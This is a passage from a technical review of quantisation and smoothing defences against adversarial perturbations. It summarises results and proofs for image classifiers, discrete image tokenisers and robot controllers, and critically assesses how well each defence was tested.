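The attack took only one step, so these figures probably overstate robustness. Xu and colleagues used a multi-step attack with about the same budget, and it fooled their undefended ImageNet classifier, a different network, on all 100 images. On ImageNet, quantising adds only three to seven points, which a stronger attack could easily remove.

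### Little gain for adversarially trained classifiers

The next table shows accuracy under attack for classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs. For each quantiser, the table gives the best result from the settings Chen and colleagues tried, which slightly favours quantising.

| Images and budget | No quantiser | Best with even levels | Best with learned points |
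|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.72% | 97.32% | 97.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 71.53% | 69.99% | 74.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.50% | 47.20% | 47.11% |
| GTSRB, 8/255 | 74.34% | 76.65% | 76.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5.20% | 12.90% | 16.00% |

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, quantising added about two points. The gain on ImageNet was larger, but the classifier there was hardly robust before quantising. Adversarially trained classifiers also did better with more colours, whereas ordinary ones did better under attack with fewer. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already moves images away from the classifier's decision boundary, so extra colours preserve detail without helping the attacker much.

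Adversarial retraining on quantised photographs also generalised badly. On CIFAR-10 with 50 colours, accuracy under attack reached nearly 100% on the training images but no more than 50% on new ones. Earlier work had found such a gap without a quantiser. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the classifier learns the correct labels for the quantised versions an attacker can reach from the training images, but an attacker starting from a new image reaches different versions.

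### Points far apart and close to the data

Chen and colleagues require a codebook to have separability (the points are far apart) and representativity (a classifier can still be accurate on the quantised images). For MNIST, two points are enough to meet both requirements. A photograph contains gradual changes of colour, so representing it well takes many points, and these inevitably lie close together.

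Chen and colleagues checked whether the colours in photographs form clusters that a better algorithm could find. For each colour in CIFAR-10, they counted the pixels within eight brightness levels of it. The training images contain about four million distinct colours. The most crowded neighbourhood held more than 1.5 million pixels, while many others held only hundreds or a few thousand. The density changed gradually, with no gaps where cell boundaries could go.

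The number of quantised images an attacker can reach from one original is the product of the number of reachable points for each pixel. In the median MNIST image, the attacker could change about 47 of the 784 pixels, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible outputs. For CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, the median was about 300²⁷⁶, as if the attacker could give 276 of the 1024 pixels any colour in the codebook.

The large number of reachable images makes a successful attack likely if tiny changes to an image change the classifier's answer, as they do with ordinary classifiers. It doesn't prove that an attack exists, because a robust classifier could classify every reachable image correctly. The argument therefore applies to quantising in front of a fragile classifier, which is also how Chen and colleagues state their conclusion.

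### What well-separated clusters would guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove that quantising works when pixels form clusters. In their model, each image starts with k true colours, any two of which differ by at least Γ in at least one channel. Random noise then shifts each pixel by at most Γ/8, with small shifts more likely than large ones.

The greedy algorithm receives only the noisy pixels. If it has enough of them and Γ is more than 16ν, it very probably finds every true colour to within an error of ν. With unlimited data, ν would be σ√(log k), where σ measures the spread of the noise.

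The theorem covers perturbations of up to 5ν. The number 5 follows from adding up distances in the tightest case, where Γ = 16ν:

1. Noise moves a pixel by up to Γ/8 = 2ν from its true colour.
2. The attacker moves it by up to another 5ν.
3. The learned point is up to ν from the true colour, so the pixel is at most 8ν from its own point.
4. Any other learned point is at least 16ν − 2ν − 5ν − ν = 8ν away.

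When Γ is more than 16ν, the pixel's own point is therefore always the nearest. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain, because the attacker may use a budget of 5ν but the classifier has to tolerate only the error ν in the learned colours. The factor depends on the distance between clusters. For a general Γ, the same addition gives a tolerated budget of 3Γ/8 − ν, which is 11ν when Γ = 32ν.

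The steps also prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the quantised image, which is a stronger result than the theorem. Accuracy under attack therefore equals accuracy on clean quantised images.

If every MNIST pixel were within 1/8 of black or white and the learned points were exactly 0 and 1, quantisation would tolerate a budget of 0.375. The measured accuracy of about 75% at a budget of 0.3 shows that real digits don't fully meet this assumption. The edges of pen strokes contain greys, and at this budget the attacker can turn any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 either black or white.

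### A certificate for individual digits

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can make the classifier wrong on a given image. Chen and colleagues compute one by listing the quantisation points that each pixel can reach. If c* is the point nearest to pixel x, the attacker can reach another point c only if

‖x − c‖ < ‖x − c*‖ + 2ε

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any channel. For a pixel of 0.3 with points at 0 and 1, this becomes 0.7 < 0.3 + 2ε, so white is within reach only when ε exceeds 0.2. An image with 20 pixels that can go either way has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible quantised versions. If the classifier is right on all of them, the image is certified against every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

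Chen and colleagues stopped when an image had more than 2²⁵ to 2³⁰ versions, depending on the budget, and counted it as uncertified.

| Budget ε | Certified | Classifier wrong on some version | Too many versions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

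At ε = 0.1, the certified accuracy of 96.43% exceeded the best earlier result the paper cites, 94.18%, which came from a more complicated method. At ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy was only 4.31%, almost entirely because of the limit on computing. The actual robustness lies somewhere between that figure and the 97.24% that the adversarially trained classifier scored under attack. For CIFAR-10, enumerating the versions would be infeasible.

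### Sensor readings and patches

The theorem would apply to sensor readings that take a few distinct values with little noise, such as those from a foot-contact switch or a gear position sensor. It would seldom apply to joint angles, because a leg moves through every angle in its swing.

The certificate could be more practical for small robots than for photographs, because bit-depth reduction leaves an attacker few enough possible versions of a Walker2d observation for a tester to check them all. The tester would have to measure how much the action changes, since a controller has no single correct action. Even a small permitted change could affect the return if it recurred at every step, so certifying individual actions would not certify the return.

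Unlike a photograph classifier, an agent also influences its own observations, so training could in principle favour movements that keep the readings away from cell edges. Neither of the control studies tested this.

Chen and colleagues say that their arguments extend to defences that replace whole patches of an image, but they don't test any. The counting argument does carry over, since a patch codebook also divides images into groups with the same output. Their measurements of single pixels don't show whether patches form separate clusters. A patch has more coordinates than a pixel, which can make its cell harder to leave, but the codebook also has to represent far more patterns. Athalye and colleagues defeated one patch-based defence, image quilting, which replaces each patch with a similar patch from clean images.

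### Models that read learned image codes

Many recent image models use a learned codebook for reasons unrelated to security. Their tokenisers work like the encoder and quantiser of the VQ-VAE, so a perturbation can grow in the encoder before it reaches the codebook. The index of each chosen quantisation point is called a token, and another model uses the sequence of tokens to classify or describe the image.

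Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that the learned codebooks in these tokenisers gave practically no protection. UniTok, a tokeniser trained on 1.28 billion image-text pairs, classified 67.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under a white-box attack with a budget of 2/255. They also built an attack that uses only the encoder and pushes its output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. This attack doesn't need the correct label, and it often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole system.

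The defence retrained the encoder to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed images. After training with perturbations of 8/255, UniTok scored 58.3% on clean ImageNet photographs and 40.3% under attack at 2/255. Training at 4/255 gave a higher clean accuracy of 66.9%, but only 31.9% under attack. The codebook did not change, so the gain in robustness came entirely from the encoder.

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compares three tokenisers that have learned codebooks with FSQ, which rounds the encoder's output to evenly spaced levels. The images are X-rays, retina photographs and pictures of skin lesions. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the score of a classifier that reads the quantised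 features directly, before and after an attack that uses no labels. The attack can change each pixel by at most 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is one brightness level.

| Tokeniser | Codebook | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | one, learned | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| UniTok | eight, learned | 0.907 | 0.721 |
| MedITok | eight, learned from medical images | 0.919 | 0.239 |
| FSQ | even levels | 0.855 | 0.769 |

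The classifier's score fell more with the evenly spaced tokeniser than with one of the learned codebooks, but less than with the other two. The tokenisers also use different encoders, so this comparison can't show which kind of spacing is safer. When the classifier was instead given images rebuilt from the tokens, an attacker with access to the labels reduced its score to 0.013 or less for all four tokenisers.

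Loughzali and colleagues also ran a version of the label-free attack that stops pushing a vector once it crosses into another cell, which separates the effect of changing a token from the effect of moving the vector far. On MedITok, this version changed 99.3% of the tokens but lowered the score only to 0.868. The full attack changed 98.6% of the tokens, moved the encoder's output about twice as far and lowered the score to 0.239. Bhagwatkar and colleagues similarly found that even failed attacks changed 125 or 126 of an image's 128 tokens. In a large codebook, neighbouring points can have nearly the same meaning for the model, so the distance moved predicts harm better than the number of tokens changed. FSQ is an exception, scoring about the same under both versions of the attack.

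The same label-free attack also changed the answers of LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that takes MedITok's output as input. At four times the budget, only 1% of its answers stayed correct, compared with 98% under the version of the attack that stops at the cell edge. In one case the model reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina. The test covered about a hundred questions and one model.

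Loughzali and colleagues also retrained the encoder, but an attack that accounted for the defence reduced the scores for rebuilt images to about zero on every learned codebook. They used only 128 images per dataset and computed the perturbations in advance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose retraining succeeded, used the whole ImageNet training set and computed new perturbations throughout. The medical result is therefore weak evidence against retraining an encoder on a larger scale.

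## Quantising noisy patches and proving robustness

An attacker who knows a fixed quantiser's codebook can calculate exactly how far to push each value to cross a cell edge. Adding random noise before quantising makes the outcome of a push uncertain. Suppose the quantisation points are 0 and 1 and a grey pixel has the value 0.45. Without noise, a push of 0.1 always changes the quantised pixel from 0 to 1. If the defence first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the pixel becomes 1 with probability 0.37 before the push and 0.63 after it. For a black pixel, the same push raises the probability only from 0.0004 to 0.004.

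Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, build a defence on this effect. It also learns a new codebook from each image it receives:

1. Pick 100 pixels of the image at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each.
2. Choose K of these noisy pixels as quantisation points, favouring pixels far from the points already chosen.
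3. Add fresh noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of the image and replace each noisy pixel with the nearest quantisation point.
4. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.
5. Repeat all this several times and return the most frequent label.

The experiments on ImageNet photographs used five points and noise of 32 brightness levels in both places. Five colours are few, but they suit each image. In a smoothed version of the defence, replacing them with eight fixed colours lowered accuracy under attack from 60.3% to 51.7% at a budget of one brightness level, and from 30.5% to 15.9% at a budget of four.

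### From KL divergence to a guarantee

The classifier's margin is the probability that it gives the correct label minus the probability that it gives the most likely wrong label, both taken over the random noise. The proof compares the distribution of quantised images from the clean image with the distribution from the attacked image.

1. The classifier receives only the quantised image, so the total variation distance between its label probabilities is no larger than the distance between the two distributions.
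2. The margin falls by at most twice that distance.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(KL/2), so the margin falls by at most √(2 KL).

The correct label therefore remains the most likely one if

KL < margin² / 2

For example, with a margin of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.08, the margin under attack is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With ten classes and 100 repetitions, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a wrong vote to about 0.3%. (Zhang and Liang print the condition with its sign reversed, but their derivation has it the right way round.)

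The remaining task is to bound the divergence for every permitted perturbation. Zhang and Liang's bound has two parts:

KL ≤ 100qε² / 2τ² + the sum over all pixels of the worst divergence for that pixel

where q is the number of colour channels. The first part covers the attacker's influence on the codebook, and the second covers the replacement of pixels once the codebook is given.

Quantising makes the second part smaller. With σ = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, noise alone leaves a divergence of 0.22 per grey pixel. Quantising to 0 or 1 reduces this to 0.14 for the pixel at 0.45 and to 0.0025 for a black one. The bound is therefore much better for an image whose pixels lie well inside their cells.

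But the bound sums over all the pixels, so it is large for photographs. At this classifier's usual input size, 299 × 299 pixels in three channels, noise of 32 levels gives a bound of about 131ε². Zhang and Liang found that quantising cut the bound to about a third, or 44ε². Since a margin cannot exceed 1, the divergence has to stay below 0.5, which limits ε to about 0.11 brightness levels even for a perfect classifier. This is consistent with their experiment, in which the ImageNet certificates were non-vacuous only for budgets below 0.1. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it cannot contain a perturbation that small.

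The certificates held for larger perturbations on MNIST, where Zhang and Liang first shrank the digits so that the sum had fewer terms. At the largest budgets, they reduced the 784 pixels to 16. Certified accuracy then stayed above the undefended classifier's measured accuracy under attack, which was 12.0% at ε = 0.1. I can't reproduce this result from the settings they give for their other MNIST experiments. With 100 sampled pixels and τ = 0.15, the codebook part alone is 22 at ε = 0.1, above the limit of 0.5. The certificates presumably used other settings, such as fixed quantisation points, which would make that part zero.

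### Noise did most of the work at small budgets

Measured accuracy was much higher than certified accuracy. The table shows results for 1000 ImageNet photographs under a ten-step white-box attack, with attack budgets in brightness levels.

| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Two-bit rounding | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
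| Noise and nearest point | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise and weighted average of points | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding without noise barely helped. At ε = 1, noise alone did as well as noise with quantising. Adding quantising to the noise helped only at larger perturbation budgets, by 16 to 18 percentage points. The undefended classifier in this table scored 99.3% on clean images. A separate experiment used an adversarially trained classifier, ten quantisation points and noise of only 16 levels. In that experiment, the full defence lowered clean accuracy from 97.1% to 88.6%.

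Zhang and Liang accounted for the randomness in their attack by averaging 100 gradients with independent noise at each step. They computed the perturbations on the last defence in the table, which is smooth, and reused them against the version that picks the nearest point. This is a weak attack on a quantiser because it doesn't account for its jumps. The results for the smooth version are better evidence because the attack used its real gradients, including those through the sampled pixels that make up the codebook. Even there, ten steps may have been too few.

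On MNIST, the defence scored 94.4% at ε = 0.1. Zhang and Liang compare this with 84% to 93.8% from methods that give certificates, but their own figure measures accuracy under only one attack, and a stronger attack could lower it. They also cite a method with 97.7% certified accuracy, which is higher than 94.4% even though certified accuracy is harder to achieve. Chen and colleagues' certificate, which checks every reachable version of a digit, gave 96.43% at the same ε.

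### Clustering patches instead of pixels

*Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) applies the same idea to square patches. A 3 × 3 patch of a colour image is a vector of 27 numbers. The defence cuts the image into patches, adds noise, and runs k-means on the noisy patches to obtain K representative patches. It then adds fresh noise to each original patch and replaces the patch with the nearest representative.

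In a second version, the patches overlap. A window moves across the image one pixel at a time, giving 900 patches for a 32 × 32 image, with most pixels in nine of them. Each output pixel is a weighted average of its values in the quantised patches that contain it. A patch's weight is proportional to exp(−βd²), where d is the Euclidean distance between the patch and its quantised version, so the patches with the closest matches count most. This version is not a strict quantiser, because the averages can take values outside the codebook.

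Quantising patches can resist a perturbation better than quantising single pixels, for the same reason that whole-vector codebooks can. Suppose the quantisation points are dark (50) and light (150), and a 2 × 2 patch contains the values 50, 50, 50 and 95. If each pixel is quantised separately, raising the last value by just over 5 turns it from dark to light. If the whole patch must become either all dark or all light, the result depends on whether its average, here 61.25, is above 100, so the attacker has to raise all four pixels by almost 39. The drawback is that the brighter pixel also disappears from the clean image.

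Dong and Mao appeal to rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, which shows that for a given number of bits, quantising many values jointly gives a smaller average error than quantising them one by one. But a smaller error doesn't by itself mean more robustness, as the k-means run on ten readings showed. The experiments also don't hold the number of bits constant, since a choice among ten colours takes 3.3 bits per pixel and a choice among 25 non-overlapping patches of nine pixels takes about half a bit per pixel.

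The next table gives Dong and Mao's results on CIFAR-10. The undefended classifier scores 89.71% on clean images. The last two rows show adversarially trained networks of the same design.

| Defence | K | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 10 | 82.64% | 19.77% | 3.54% |
| Single pixels | 25 | 86.34% | 2.16% | 0.07% |
| Separate patches, side 2 | 20 | 73.65% | 53.51% | 37.78% |
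| Overlapping patches, side 3 | 25 | 81.03% | 66.88% | 56.03% |
| Overlapping patches, side 4 | 25 | 77.57% | 68.04% | 62.04% |
| Fast adversarial training | – | 85.51% | 58.65% | 22.08% |
| MART | – | 83.07% | 57.57% | 32.19% |

Overlapping patches of side 3 beat ten-colour clustering by 47 points at ε = 8, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pixel method, because Dong and Mao used noise of 4 brightness levels for their own defences and apparently for this one. Zhang and Liang used noise of 32 levels on ImageNet and found that their defence performed very badly without noise.

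### Reasons to doubt the 66.88%

The result would be remarkable if it held up. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of attacks, the entries ranked third to sixth for CIFAR-10 have about 70% to 72% robust accuracy. At least three of them used 50 million extra synthetic images for training. Dong and Mao report robust accuracy within a few points of this from preprocessing the input of a small classifier that had no robust training.

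Their 2023 attack was a 20-step gradient search. The paper doesn't mention averaging over the noise or explain how gradients passed through the k-means step and the choice of the nearest patch. Without a differentiable substitute for that choice, the attack loses much of the useful gradient. The weights in the overlapping version may hide more of it. With pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 and β = 0.1, a patch whose squared distance is 100 larger gets a weight 22,000 times smaller, so nearly all the weight usually goes to one patch.

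The MNIST results show one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. When the budget tripled from 0.08 to 0.24, accuracy with overlapping patches fell only from 96.77% to 96.52%. Either the defence is almost perfect in this range or the search was failing.

In a revised version of the paper, *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2025), Dong and Mao acknowledge that the defences obscure gradients, but report that they remain effective against attacks that use the straight-through estimate and attacks that average over the noise. This improves on the 2023 test, but the straight-through estimate ignores the attacker's influence on the codebook if it treats the whole defence as the identity. Each representative patch is the mean of the patches assigned to it, so changing one pixel also moves the representative that replaces many other patches. A stronger attack would keep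 these assignments fixed during each step, compute gradients through the means, and average over many draws of the noise. Until somebody reports such a test, I would treat 66.88% as an upper estimate.

### No certificate at the budgets that matter

Dong and Mao reuse Zhang and Liang's theorem and conclude that patches give higher certified accuracy than single pixels, but their 2023 paper reports no certified accuracy. It estimates the KL divergence between each clean image and one attacked version of it, whereas a certificate has to cover every permitted version. Dong and Mao note that the estimates also depend heavily on a setting of the statistical model used to fit the distributions. Even so, single pixels had lower divergence than patches at small budgets, the only budgets at which such a certificate might be possible.

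At ε = 8, no certificate of this kind is possible for their defence. One permitted perturbation brightens the whole image by 8 levels (leaving aside pixels that are already near white), which brightens every patch, the codebook and the output by the same amount. The average brightness of the quantised image hardly varies between runs, because the noise of 4 levels largely cancels over thousands of values. The clean and brightened distributions therefore barely overlap, and their divergence is far above 0.5. The change in brightness probably wouldn't affect a classifier's prediction, but the theorem requires the quantised images themselves to be nearly indistinguishable.

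A codebook fixed in advance avoids part of this problem, because the attacker can't move its points.

### Exact averages over random cell edges

Randomising the cell edges and averaging over all their possible positions can also give a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, do this for inputs scaled from 0 to 1. For each coordinate, they draw a split point between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. A split below 1 divides the range into two cells, and the value becomes the midpoint of its cell. With a split at 0.4, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.8 becomes 0.7. If the split is above 1, every value becomes 0.5, so the coordinate gives the classifier no information.

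A perturbation changes a quantised value only if the split falls between the original and perturbed values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ for a change of size |δᵢ|. The chance that at least one quantised value changes is therefore at most the sum of the |δᵢ| divided by 2λ, and the average score for a class can't move by more than that. If the best class leads the second by d, no perturbation whose |δᵢ| sum to less than λd can change the prediction.

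The proof doesn't require the splits of different coordinates to be independent, so a single draw can set them all. Stored images have only 256 levels, and only splits between neighbouring levels matter. At λ = 2, this leaves 1020 possible draws, few enough to run the classifier on every one. The average is then exact, and the method works for any classifier. Earlier certificates of this type held only with high probability and used 100,000 random samples per image.

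The certificate is limited because its budget restricts the sum of the changes rather than each change separately. With λ = 2 and a lead of 0.6, it covers a total change of 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 306 brightness levels. An attacker could use that to turn one black value white, but spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is a tenth of a level each. A budget of 8 levels per value adds up to a total of 96. Covering it would need λ of at least 96, and with one shared draw the classifier would then receive a plain grey image in more than 99% of its runs.

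A robot has far fewer inputs. Suppose Walker2d's 17 readings are normalised, clipped to between −5 and 5, and rounded to steps of 0.05. A budget of 0.05 per reading is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 17 changes total at most 0.085. At λ = 0.5, the controller would average its torques over 200 possible splits, and no permitted perturbation could change an average torque by more than 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. This calculation isn't from Levine and Feizi, whose experiments are on images. The policy would have to learn to walk from readings that each take only two values under any one split, which could greatly reduce its clean return.

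### Covering a whole episode

Certifying individual actions does not certify the return over a walk of 1000 steps. The KL approach can cover the whole walk by adding up the divergences at each step. To keep the attacker from changing the expected return by more than a tenth of its possible range, the total would have to stay below 0.02, or 0.00002 per step. Gaussian noise alone on 17 readings would have to be about 650 times as large as the perturbation budget. Quantising with a fixed codebook would reduce the noise needed, but only if nearly all the readings stayed far from cell edges. Learning a codebook from the current input isn't possible because a Walker2d observation is a single vector, with nothing to cluster.

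Deterministic smoothing limits the change in each torque. A guarantee on the return would also require a bound on how far the robot's posture can drift when its torques are slightly wrong at every step, which is hard to obtain for a robot that can fall over.

The tolerance radius of a fixed codebook is better suited to episodes. If every observation in an episode has a radius above ε, the attacker can't change the robot's course, so the certificate covers the whole episode without sampling or assumptions about the policy network. However, the certificate is lost if a single observation fails this test. In episodes of 1,000 observations, if each observation had an independent 99% chance of passing, only about 4 episodes in 100,000 would be certified from start to finish. With a 99.99% chance, about 90% of episodes would be certified.

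The robot can also run the test while it walks. The true observation lies within ε of the reported one, so if the reported observation has a radius above ε, both are in the same cell and the policy's input is correct. When the test fails, the controller could slow down or consult another sensor. Those responses don't restore the guarantee for the full episode, but the operator can see from the failed tests which steps an attacker could have influenced.
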